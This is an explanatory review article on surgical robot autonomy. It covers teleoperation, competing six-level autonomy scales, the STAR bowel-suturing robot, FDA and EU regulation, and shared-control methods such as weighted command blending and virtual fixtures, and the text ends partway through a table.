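# Degree of autonomy in robotic surgery, operator workload and patient safety

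## Surgical robots and the division of control

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds or moves instruments during an operation. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) trace these machines back to AESOP, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 1993. AESOP positions the endoscope, the thin camera that surgeons pass into the body. Some later machines only copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, and others cut bone according to a plan while the surgeon watches. They differ in their degree of autonomy, which is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task the machine does without the operator. The operator is the person who controls or supervises the machine, usually a surgeon.

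Both the FDA and Intuitive, the largest manufacturer, are wary of the word "robot". The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* page describes the usual device as "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. Intuitive's *About da Vinci Systems*, written for patients, states, "Robots don't perform surgery." That is accurate for the company's da Vinci, the dominant system, but less accurate for some of the other machines that the FDA has cleared.

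### A teleoperated operation

In a gallbladder removal with a da Vinci robot, the team makes a few small incisions, places a port in each, and attaches the robot's arms to the ports. The robot has three or four hinged arms, mounted on a cart at the table, which carry the endoscope and the instruments. The surgeon then moves to a console several feet from the table, which shows a magnified three-dimensional picture from the endoscope and has a control for each hand. Another cart holds supporting equipment, such as the light source, the suction pump and the unit that supplies current for cutting and sealing tissue.

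In teleoperated surgery, the robot reproduces the surgeon's hand movements at the instrument tips and makes no decisions. A computer scales the motion down and filters out tremor, and on the newest model it can also return some sense of force to the surgeon's fingers. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the force-sensing instruments received European clearance in September 2026.

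Control of a robotic operation is already divided among people, because the surgeon at the console relies on an assistant at the bedside. According to UCSF's *General Surgery Residency Program Curriculum for Robotic Surgery* (2023), the hand controls work only while the surgeon's head is inside the viewer, so the surgeon cannot look at the patient directly while operating. The surgeon and the assistant talk through a microphone and speaker. The assistant serves as the surgeon's "eyes and ears", swaps instruments on the robot's arms, suctions blood, passes in sutures and holds tissue out of the way.

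The surgeon still makes the decisions, including where to point the camera, which layer of tissue to open, whether the tube in view is the one to clip, how hard to grip, when to switch on the electrical current, and when a step is done or the plan has to change. Some of these decisions depend on indirect cues. For example, senior surgeons at UCSF use a form to assess whether trainees can judge grip strength from the way the tissue responds.

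### The four parts of a stitch

Any surgical action has four parts: sensing, planning, executing and monitoring. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment with some autonomy, divides actions slightly differently. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, its division is based on who or what generates an option, selects it, executes it and monitors it. This section combines generating and selecting into planning, and lists sensing separately because soft tissue moves and changes shape under the instruments.

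A single stitch, joining two cut ends of bowel, contains all four.

| Part | What the surgeon does | What it looks like when the machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Finds both cut edges, judges the thickness of the wall, keeps track of the needle | Cameras and software locate the edges and the needle in three dimensions |
| Planning | Chooses where the needle enters and leaves, and how far from the last stitch | Software proposes the entry and exit points |
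| Executing | Turns the needle through both walls and pulls the thread tight | The arm drives the needle and tensions the thread |
| Monitoring | Checks that the needle caught both walls and that nothing is tearing | Software compares position and force with what it expected, and halts the arm on a mismatch |

The parts of a stitch can be automated one at a time. Software might only mark the tissue edges on the surgeon's screen, taking over a little of the sensing and leaving the rest of the stitch to the surgeon. It might also propose entry points, which the surgeon accepts or moves. The robot's arm might then drive the needle along the accepted path while the surgeon watches for tearing.

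In shared control, the operator and the machine shape the motion at the same time. For example, the surgeon steers the needle towards the bowel while the software nudges it towards the planned entry point or resists when the needle strays. Such a software boundary or guide is called a virtual fixture. In supervised autonomy, the machine carries out the whole stitch while the operator watches, approves and can take over. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) worked this way. Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible* describes how it planned and sewed stitches in excised pig tissue and in living pigs under a surgeon's supervision. *ArthroCut* (2026), a paper on robotic knee replacement, places such arrangements on a spectrum from pure teleoperation to fully autonomous execution. Researchers commonly number the steps from 0 to 5.

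Any arrangement between full operator control and full autonomy needs handovers, in which control passes from machine to operator or back. They are easy to overlook when everything goes well. But if the needle slips halfway through the second wall and the arm stops, the surgeon has to take over a needle at an angle set by the robot and work out what went wrong before moving it.

A robot can move the needle without a human hand and still have little autonomy. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes automatic behaviour, in which a robot runs through a fixed sequence, from autonomous behaviour, in which it changes its plan as events unfold. A robot that sews a pre-programmed row of stitches and carries on after the bowel has shifted has taken over little more than the execution. To be more autonomous, it has to close the loop by measuring the tissue,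 comparing the measurement with a model of good surgery and correcting the error. Robot control loops typically do this between 100 and 1,000 times a second. According to Battaglia and colleagues, the hard part is defining good surgery in a form that a computer can compare with a measurement.

### Who controls operations in late 2026

Robotic surgery is now routine. Intuitive's (2026) preliminary results put the number of da Vinci operations at about 3,153,000 in 2025, up from about 2,683,000 in 2024. The company forecast growth of 13% to 15% for 2026, to roughly 3.6 million. It had 11,395 systems installed by the end of March 2026, according to its first-quarter figures (Intuitive, 2026). Competing systems such as Versius and Hugo, in which a surgeon also controls the arms, add to these totals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites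 a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons did about three in four minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments rather than a robot. The robotic share has probably risen since.

Nearly all robotic surgery is teleoperation. Lee and colleagues reviewed FDA records up to December 2023 and found 49 distinct surgical robots, of which 42 (86%) worked under the surgeon's continuous control. Four could run pre-programmed actions for a particular task, and three could generate a plan for the individual patient. These figures count products, and the da Vinci is among the 42, so the surgeon-controlled share of robotic operations is likely to be higher than 86%. Little has changed since the review, and *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) still describes surgical robots as "fundamentally human-in-the-loop",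 with limited autonomy for single tasks.

Robots that carry out part of a treatment themselves are exceptions, but they predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. In hip and knee replacement, robots such as ROBODOC and TSolution One mill the bone. The surgeon approves a plan, the team registers the patient's anatomy (matches the coordinates of the plan to the bone on the table), and the machine cuts while the surgeon supervises. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for this kind of device describes the robot as executing planned movements "under user supervision". In radiotherapy, the CyberKnife positions a radiation beam and delivers a dose that clinicians planned beforehand. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) adds laser eye surgery, where the lasers run a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. It argues that medicine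 accepted autonomous devices years ago without calling them autonomous, which is hard to dispute for these three uses.

Planning in advance works less well outside bone surgery. A bone holds its shape between the scan and the cut, so most of the sensing and planning can happen before the operation starts. Bowel slides, swells and bleeds, so less can be settled beforehand. A few soft-tissue robots have still been used on patients, including AquaBeam and ARTAS, which each repeat one narrow task. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet after the team has completed a treatment map, and ARTAS harvests hair follicles.

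Battaglia and colleagues noticed that most robots in or near clinical use sat at the two ends of the autonomy spectrum. They attributed this to the difficulty of building a machine that moves an instrument together with a person. In their view, it is easier to take all the intelligence out of the robot, as with the da Vinci, or to take the human, the least predictable element, out of the control loop, as with ROBODOC. Some orthopaedic and neurosurgical platforms now occupy part of the middle, with preset trajectories and virtual safety boundaries.

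Autonomous work on soft tissue otherwise remains in the laboratory. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing kidney tumours, reports that autonomous surgery is still largely limited to academic research and names ethical and regulatory concerns among the barriers. Researchers test these systems on phantoms, which are artificial models of anatomy, and ex vivo, on tissue taken from an animal or a person. The robot SRT-H, for example, removed eight pig gallbladders ex vivo. They also test in vivo, in living animals or people, where tissue bleeds and moves.

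The project that Yee and colleagues describe went through all three, and shows how mixed the division of control can be in practice. Surgeons first rehearsed removing the appendix of dead rabbits, set inside a training phantom, using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with sensors. They then recorded 849 demonstrations in four live rabbits. A neural network trained on those recordings moved two robot arms in four other live rabbits and completed the operation in three. The surgeon selected each phase (approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting) by pressing a key. The team had intended software to select the phase, but its phase recognition failed on images from the endoscope used in the live operations. The cutting current could flow only when five conditions were met at once, including an operator interlock. Yee and colleagues call this shared autonomy and explicitly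 do not claim full autonomy. In the terms used here it is closer to supervised autonomy, since the surgeon chose the phase and the network moved the instruments.

A surgical robot can look advanced without being autonomous. In July 2026 a team reported that two humanoid robots had completed two operations in a preclinical trial, including a gallbladder removal, but surgeons controlled them remotely (UC San Diego, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*). According to the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), participants expected humans to keep leading complex surgery on deformable tissue for the foreseeable future, with autonomy arriving task by task.

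### From autonomy to workload to safety

Researchers give several reasons for wanting more autonomy in surgical robots. *SurgAM* (2026), a paper on recognising where an instrument can safely act on tissue, lists greater precision, less surgeon fatigue and more uniform procedures. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) lists precision, fewer errors and better outcomes. Together, these reasons suggest that more autonomy lowers the operator's workload (the mental and physical demand of the task), and that a lower workload makes patients safer. This hope is reasonable, but either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

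A surgeon who no longer drives the needle may do less physical work, but still has to follow what the arm is doing, anticipate its next move and stay ready to step in. How much effort remains depends heavily on how often the robot needs correcting, because checking and repairing its stitches can be more tiring than sewing them. Average workload can also be misleading. If the robot does the easy stretches and gives control back when something goes wrong, the operator has a long period of low workload and then a sudden peak. Some of the work may also move to other people in the room. *Evolving surgical teams* foresees scrub nurses supervising robotic assistants.

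A lower workload does not necessarily protect patients. An operator with little to do may stop looking closely, or may accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. Surgeons build skill through repetition, and as Nordqvist points out, the routine steps on which they practise may be the first that machines take over, which would leave them less prepared to take control when needed. Patients also come to harm for reasons that have little to do with the surgeon's workload, such as a robot clipping the wrong duct. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* links poor communication within the team to more complications and deaths.

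Autonomy could also help patients without changing the operator's workload, for example if a machine placed stitches more evenly than a surgeon does. Lower workload is therefore not evidence of safer surgery, or vice versa. To test how the two are connected, a study would have to vary the degree of autonomy and measure both the operator's workload and the patient's outcomes. Battaglia and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2021 and found 22 studies or reviews of guidance during learning tasks, only a few of them in robotic surgery, and three studies of how training affected patient outcomes. They found none that had measured how full or partial autonomy affected patients.

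## How degrees of autonomy are defined

How much a surgical robot does by itself is usually described by its level of autonomy, a single number from 0 to 5. Most later scales build on *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017). Engineers already had agreed levels for self-driving cars but not for medical robots, so this editorial proposed six levels as "one possible framework" for discussion.

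### The six levels

| Level | Who does what | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the operator's commands | A teleoperated arm copies the surgeon's hand, with the motion scaled down |
| 1, robot assistance | The operator has continuous control, and the robot guides or resists | A virtual fixture keeps a bone saw inside the planned cut |
| 2, task autonomy | The operator starts a task and the robot performs it | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it |
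| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes strategies, and the operator selects or approves one | The robot draws up two stitching plans and the surgeon picks one |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot performs any operation that a general surgeon could |

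The level 3 example comes from later work. Yang and colleagues illustrated that level with an artificial leg that senses when its wearer wants to move. They thought some medical devices had reached level 3 by 2017, and they regarded a level 5 surgeon as science fiction.

Level 1 and level 2 differ in whether the operator's control is continuous or discrete. At level 1, the surgeon steers the instrument the whole time, even if software limits where it can go. At level 2, the surgeon gives separate commands, such as where to sew and when to start, and the arm moves by itself in between. One way to tell the levels apart is to imagine the surgeon letting go. A saw constrained by a virtual fixture stops moving, because the fixture only limits motion that the surgeon's hand supplies, whereas a level 2 suturing robot keeps sewing.

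### Two revisions of the scale

*Autonomy for Surgical Robots* (Haidegger, 2019) kept the six numbers but changed what several of them mean. *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2020) explains that the definitions changed because most current research falls in the middle of the original scale, which doesn't measure how much human supervision a robot needs there. To take over safely, a surgeon must clearly understand what the robot is doing and what it will do next, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In Nagy and Haidegger's view, the levels differ in how much time the surgeon has to react.

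On Haidegger's scale, level 0 means surgery with no active robot, so teleoperation moves up to level 1. Level 2 covers single tasks, such as closing a wound or drilling bone under image guidance. At level 3, the robot completes a large section of a procedure and makes minor decisions under human supervision. At level 4, it carries out a complete procedure from a plan that a human has approved. The human can then only press the emergency stop, and the robot has to be able to finish even if nobody responds to its request for help. A level 5 robot has to succeed where the best human operator would fail. This is much stricter than the original level 5, which only requires the robot to manage without a human.

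Haidegger's name for level 3, "supervised autonomy", can cause confusion, because the term in its wider sense covers even a single stitch.

*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a 2021 review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, kept the original names but made the definitions more precise. Under these definitions, the surgeon supplies all the information that a level 2 robot needs for its task. A level 3 robot extracts that information, including where each stitch should go, from its own images and updates the plan as it works. A level 4 robot plans and carries out a whole sequence of tasks. The review also widened level 1 to include help that involves no movement, such as software that suggests where to place the ports or overlays the outline of a tumour on the endoscope's picture.

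### Rating each function separately

Researchers had divided work between people and machines before surgical robots existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation, from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it all. Most of the levels concern decisions. For example, the computer might offer options, recommend one, act once the human approves, or act unless the human stops it in time. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function could have its own degree of automation, so a machine could be highly automated in gathering information but much less so in choosing an action.

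The technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), applies a similar method to medical equipment. According to its introduction, the working group hoped that a degree of autonomy would distinguish medical robots from other devices, but then realised that plenty of ordinary equipment has one too. One of the report's worked examples is the automated external defibrillator. SAGES (2025), a society of American surgeons, makes a related point about surgical tools, which now include powered staplers that sense how far they have compressed the tissue.

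The assessor goes through generating, selecting, executing and monitoring, the last of which here includes sensing, and records for each whether the human does it, the computer does it, or both do. One version of the method, which Nagy and Haidegger reproduce, lists ten combinations, numbered 0 to 9:

- In teleoperation (number 1), the human generates and selects the options, and the equipment helps with execution.
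- In guided decision (number 6), the computer generates the options, the human has to choose among them, and the computer executes the choice.
- In operator monitoring (number 8), the computer also makes the choice, while the human watches and intervenes if necessary.

Nagy and Haidegger also describe a numerical version, in which each function gets a score from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully autonomous) and the total is normalised. With equal weights, the degree of autonomy (DoA) is the average:

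DoA = (monitoring + generating + selecting + executing) / 4

This method shows where the system is autonomous, but it takes more work than quoting a level. Lee and colleagues also object that the technical report covers only technical measures and leaves out how the surgeon and robot interact.

### STAR as a worked example

The bowel-sewing robot STAR shows how much an autonomy rating depends on who assigns it. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that joins two ends of bowel through small incisions. Temporary stitches hold the bowel up inside the abdomen, and a near-infrared camera detects markers on its corners.

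When the operator starts the planning, STAR waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, maps the tissue surface and generates two plans, one with even spacing and one with extra stitches at the corners. It discards any plan that it predicts would make the tool collide with the tissue. After the operator chooses a plan, STAR places the first stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight. It then images the tissue again. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 mm, STAR notifies the operator, who starts a new round of planning. Otherwise it goes on to the next stitch. If a stitch misses one of the two layers, the operator adjusts the position slightly and repeats the stitch.

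| Function | STAR's part | The people's part | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Tracks the markers and breathing, measures tissue movement, detects tool failures | Watch the camera picture and judge whether each stitch has held | Shared |
| Generating | Draws up and filters the stitching plans | Start the planning | Computer |
| Selecting | None | Choose a plan and approve any new one | Human |
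| Executing | Moves the tool, places the stitch and tightens it | Clear the thread and redo missed stitches | Computer, mostly |

This pattern matches guided decision, number 6 on the list of ten. If a shared function counts as a half, the score is (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4, or about 0.63. Another assessor could reasonably treat execution as shared, because more than 83% of the suturing ran autonomously, according to Saeidi and colleagues, and the operator had to adjust the rest. The overall score would then be 0.5. A third assessor might rate a single stitch instead of the whole row. Once the operator has approved a plan, STAR moves from stitch to stitch without further approval, provided the tissue stays still. The computer then makes the selection, so the pattern becomes operator monitoring and the score is 0.88.

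The six-level scales give equally mixed results. STAR proposes plans and a human picks one, which is almost word for word the original definition of level 3. But Yang and colleagues also wrote that a level 3 surgical robot can work "without close oversight", and STAR's operator checks every stitch. On Haidegger's scale, STAR's level depends on whether joining the bowel is a large section of an operation (level 3) or one task within it (level 2, like closing a wound). Saeidi and colleagues cite this procedure as an example of Haidegger's level 3. By the standard of Attanasio and colleagues, STAR reaches level 3 because it works out the position of each stitch, though it depends on markers and cannot revise its plan without the operator.

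The earlier 2016 version of STAR caused less disagreement. It sewed bowel that was held still outside the body, and the operator monitored each sub-step. Yang et al., Attanasio et al. and Saeidi et al. all classify it as level 2.

### Levels of the robots on the market

The FDA review by Lee and colleagues is still the main count of surgical robots by level of autonomy. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots. Their scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), runs from 1 to 5, so a purely teleoperated robot is at level 1.

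| Level | Robots | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 (86%) | da Vinci |
| 2 | 4 (8%) | Senhance (abdominal surgery), CorPath GRX (blood vessels), AquaBeam (prostate), TMINI (knee) |
| 3 | 3 (6%) | TSolution One (bone milling), ARTAS iX (hair follicles), Mona Lisa (prostate biopsy) |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | None |

The highest level of autonomy among cleared robots has hardly changed. Of the 34 robots first cleared from 2015 onwards, only one, the TSolution One in 2015, reached level 3. Level 2 robots have appeared gradually since 2017.

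Writers in 2026 still rely on these figures, though not always accurately. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the shares of 86% and 6% but says the level 3 systems can perform tasks such as suturing, although none of the three systems sutures.

Other authors place the same machines at different levels. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, put most commercial systems at level 0. They differ from Lee and colleagues mainly because the two papers assign teleoperation to different levels. The disagreement over bone-milling robots is larger. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3, while Gumbs and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 4. Haidegger gives bone drilling, a similar task, as an example of level 2.

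Even the test for level 2 gives inconsistent results. The CorPath GRX, a robot for steering wires through blood vessels, can rotate the wire automatically as the operator pulls it back. Attanasio and colleagues treat this as level 1 assistance, but Lee and colleagues put the robot at level 2. Lee and colleagues also put the TMINI, a hand-held tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand, at level 2, although a surgeon holding the tool seems to have continuous control.

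### Objections to a single number

A basic weakness of the levels is that a single number can't describe a robot whose functions are automated to different degrees. With the Senhance, for example, the surgeon teleoperates the instruments, much as with a da Vinci, but the robot's automated functions include control of the camera.

A robot's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to how well it works. Nagy and Haidegger describe several experiments on artificial tissue that would all count as level 2. In one, a robot had a success rate of 96% at removing small fragments and 70% at cutting out a marked shape. In another, a robot found and removed a simulated tumour in five of ten trials.

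A higher level of autonomy does not necessarily mean more danger. For example, a hair-harvesting robot is at level 3, while a da Vinci robot cutting beside a major artery is at level 1. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure. Nagy and Haidegger agree that risk need not rise with autonomy, but point out that autonomy changes what happens after a failure, because a surgeon who has lost track of the robot may be unable to rescue the situation.

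The step from level 2 to level 3 is the least clearly defined, as STAR shows. Depending on the author, it is defined by who proposes the plan, how closely the human watches, how much of the operation the robot performs, or whether the robot can revise its own plan. These criteria usually change together, but they can vary independently.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* supplements the autonomy level with two five-point scales, one for the complexity of the environment and one for the complexity of the task. A robot that moves pegs on a training board and one that sews bowel in a living pig could both be at level 2 for autonomy, but moving pegs scores 1 on both added scales, while sewing bowel scores 5 for environment and 4 for task.

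Another remedy is to assign a level to each task instead of each robot. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026), in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, propose this for colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. Software that highlights possible polyps is level 1, because the doctor confirms each one. A robot that keeps the camera centred in the bowel is level 2. They also name a likely failure and a fallback for each task. For example, if the robot loses track while advancing the camera, the doctor takes over by hand. They suggest specifying who selects, executes and monitors each action, and when control must return to the doctor.

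Giving each task its own level is more informative than giving one level to the whole robot, although Manfredi and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal. Some vagueness also remains, since four of the seven tasks in their table are rated "1–2". They acknowledge that the LASR scale was designed for physical robots, so applying it to image-reading software is only an analogy.

Supporters of levels can argue that regulators, hospitals and surgeons need a common vocabulary, even a crude one. Lee and colleagues want levels to serve as a baseline for device standards, surgical practice and liability. Gumbs and colleagues argue that an operating room is safe only if someone has named and evaluated the level of every tool in it. The case for a common vocabulary is convincing for communication, provided that authors say which scale they are using. In regulation, the use of levels is more a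 hope than current practice, because the FDA puts robots from level 1 to level 3 in the same risk class.

### How regulators limit autonomy

The FDA has three main routes to market. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. De Novo is for new kinds of device of low or moderate risk, which can then serve as predicates. Premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, is for high-risk (Class III) devices.

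All 49 robots in the review by Lee and colleagues are in Class II, for moderate risk. Forty-four used the 510(k) route and five used De Novo. The route depends more on novelty than on autonomy. All three level 3 robots used 510(k), while four of the five De Novo robots were at level 1. Clearance allows a company to sell a device but "doesn't guarantee better outcomes", according to *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* on the trade site Surgical Robotics Technology. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

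In the United States, the surgeon's role limits autonomy in practice. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which implies continuous control by the surgeon and hardly fits a bone-milling robot. According to Lee and colleagues, surgeons manage the risk of level 2 and 3 robots by reviewing automated actions and deciding which to carry out. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots. They also warn of "predicate creep", in which small changes, each producing a device equivalent to the last, add up to a very different device.

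Robots at levels 4 and 5 might have to go through premarket approval (PMA), which would be expensive. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey that put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through PMA. The average times were 10 and 54 months, but they are not directly comparable, because the first runs from the initial filing and the second from the first contact with the FDA. These figures are old, but a gap that large would give companies a strong reason to keep new robots similar to existing ones.

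A robot that makes its own medical decisions also raises a legal difficulty, because it is arguably practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design and the medical profession could license the robot, as it does human surgeons.

International standards deal with hazards and do not set a maximum level of autonomy. IEC 80601-2-77, the safety standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment, was published in 2019. Before its publication, Nagy and Haidegger wrote that it covers heat and mechanical hazards and the usability trials that manufacturers have to run. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, which is only guidance, helps manufacturers account for the degree of autonomy when they assess risk.

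The European Union has regulated surgical robots under the Medical Device Regulation since May 2021. The Regulation also classifies devices by risk rather than by level of autonomy, but one rule bears on autonomy. It places a treatment device in Class III, the highest risk class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, as in a closed-loop system. A robot that replanned its stitches from its own images could arguably fall under this rule. Gumbs and colleagues criticise the Regulation for assuming that a device stays the same after certification, because software that learns may change.

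The EU's AI Act limits autonomy more directly. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, and it requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind surgical robots. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Once the duties apply, a level 5 robot working with nobody in charge would be hard to reconcile with them. Haidegger's level 4 would be less clear-cut, because the operator could stop the robot but could not correct individual stitches.

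## How the degree of autonomy is set and changed during an operation

A robot's level of autonomy describes what it can do, but doesn't determine whether the robot or the surgeon acts at each moment of an operation. Designers can decide this in advance, or the surgeon can decide while operating. Software can also decide, based on the stage of the task, signs of mental strain in the surgeon, or the system's confidence in its next action.

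### Fixed before the operation

With most robots, including the da Vinci and the bone-milling robots, the division of control is part of the design, so everyone in the room knows who will do what. But a plan made in advance may no longer match the patient's anatomy when the robot acts.

Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, tested a robot that inserted a needle into a phantom of the abdomen in a fixed sequence of movements. After the surgeon confirmed that the needle was mounted, the robot brought it near the phantom, then moved it in a straight line to the skin and on to the target, without checking for collisions during the last two movements. If the needle missed, the system switched to teleoperation so that the surgeon could pull it out and reinsert it. The team simulated the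 miss, so the experiment tested the switch to teleoperation but not whether the robot could recognise a real miss.

### Chosen by the surgeon

The surgeon can also change the degree of autonomy during the operation with a pedal, button, gesture or spoken command, as surgeons already do with commercial robotic endoscope holders. *Robotic Endoscope Control via Autonomous Instrument Tracking* (2021) proposes a holder that needs no switch. The surgeon lets go of one instrument and takes hold of the endoscope, and the holder continues to support the endoscope's weight and damp tremor.

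*A comparison of assistive methods for suturing in MIRS* (Fontanelli, Yang and Siciliano, 2018) describes a more elaborate version built on the da Vinci Research Kit, which combines retired da Vinci hardware with open software. The surgeon touches the tissue where the needle should enter and leave, and the software calculates a circular path between the two points. To start inserting or extracting the needle, the surgeon squeezes the left and right hand controls in a set order, like a password, and then holds down a pedal. Releasing the pedal stops the assistance.

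Ten engineers and surgeons used this system on a phantom in four ways:

- In teleoperation, they controlled the needle completely.
- With a virtual fixture, they moved the needle along the path while the robot set its angle.
- With "orientation mapping", they turned one wrist to advance the needle, and the robot kept it on the path.
- In supervised control, the robot drove the needle, and they could stop it.

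Teleoperation took about twice as long as the assisted methods and put about twice as much sideways force on the tissue. Supervised control was the most precise and had the lowest workload scores, but it succeeded less than 75% of the time. It failed when the needle was positioned wrongly in the gripper, when the participant had chosen a poor stitch or when the needle did not emerge on the far side. With the two shared methods, participants could correct such errors as they went. Six in ten participants preferred orientation mapping, and two in ten preferred supervised control.

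A drawback of leaving the choice to the surgeon is that the surgeon has to notice that a change is needed and then make it, possibly at a busy moment. The surgeon may also forget which mode is active. Fontanelli's team reduced this risk by requiring continuous pressure on the pedal and displaying the active mode on the screen.

### Blending two commands

In shared control, the operator and the machine do not have to take turns. The simplest way to combine their commands is a weighted average:

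u = a·u_robot + (1 − a)·u_human

Here u is the command that the robot carries out, such as a velocity, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the surgeon has full control, and at a = 1 the robot does. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats switching as the special case in which a jumps between 0 and 1. Some papers put the weight on the human's command instead, so a = 1 means that the surgeon has full control.

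Suppose a is 0.75, the robot's command is to move the needle right at 4 mm per second, and the surgeon's is to move it right at 2 mm per second. The needle moves right at 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 mm per second. The surgeon then sees a blood vessel on the right and steers left at 4 mm per second, which counts as −4. The result is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2, so the needle keeps moving towards the vessel at 2 mm per second. To stop it, the surgeon would have to steer left at 12 mm per second.

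Weighting the surgeon's and the robot's commands equally can also be dangerous. If a blood vessel is straight ahead and the surgeon steers left around it while the robot steers right, either command alone would be safe, but together the sideways movements cancel out and the needle goes straight into the vessel.

Designers have tried several remedies, mostly outside surgery. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's weight at 0.8, so that the person always has some control. This protection is limited, because at 0.8 the person needs a command four times as strong as the robot's to hold the robot still. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) addresses the problem more directly, by raising the person's weight when the two commands differ widely, so that the person can break away from the robot's command. *BlenDAgger*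 (2026) also gives the person more control when the commands diverge, but changes the weight gradually so that the person can react. A surgeon steering away from a vessel would therefore regain control only after a delay.

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out that the difficult part of using the formula is usually choosing the weight. The weight depends on the task, the user's skill and intentions, and how uncertain the robot is.

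### Virtual fixtures and the German Aerospace Center's system

A virtual fixture shares control through forces the surgeon can feel. In *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures*, Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues describe a system at the German Aerospace Center that uses one fixture for teleoperation, shared control and autonomous motion. The system's levels 0, 1 and 2 correspond to those of the original six-level scale.

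The system starts with a path for the instrument tip, such as a curve from a ring to its peg. An invisible cylinder, called the dead zone, surrounds the path, and the tip moves freely inside it. If the surgeon pushes the tip through the wall, the software simulates a spring and a damper between the tip and the wall. The spring pulls harder the further the tip strays, the damper resists fast movement, and the surgeon feels the combined force in the hand controller. For example, if the cylinder's radius is 5 mm and the tip is 7 mm from the path, the spring is stretched by 2 mm. With a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, which Fontanelli's team used for needle insertion, the spring would pull with a force of 0.6 newtons.

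The radius of the dead zone sets what Hagmann and colleagues call the degree of shared control. The surgeon selects a value k between 0 and 1, and the software calculates the radius as

radius = k × largest radius that the task allows

A dead zone with a smaller radius keeps the instrument tip closer to the path but leaves less room for fine movements by hand. A similar dead zone for rotation limits how far the instrument can tilt.

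To produce autonomous motion, the software shrinks the dead zone to nothing and applies a constant forward force to a small virtual mass on the path. The mass slides along the path and pulls the instrument with it through the spring. Its motion follows the equation

M × acceleration + D × velocity = forward force + force from the spring

where M is the virtual mass and D is the damping. The spring also transmits resistance back to the mass, so the surgeon can slow the robot down by holding back the hand controller, or speed it up by pushing forwards.

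| Setting | Level 0, teleoperation | Level 1, shared control | Level 2, autonomous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward force along the path | 0 | 0 | Above 0 (2 newtons in the tests) |
| Radius of the dead zone | Follows the tip, so the surgeon never feels the wall | Set by the surgeon's choice of k | 0 |
| Rotational dead zone | Follows the instrument | Set by the surgeon's choice | 0 |
| Force that resizes the dead zone | 0 | Acts until the radius reaches the chosen value | 0 |
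| Length of the dead zone along the path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

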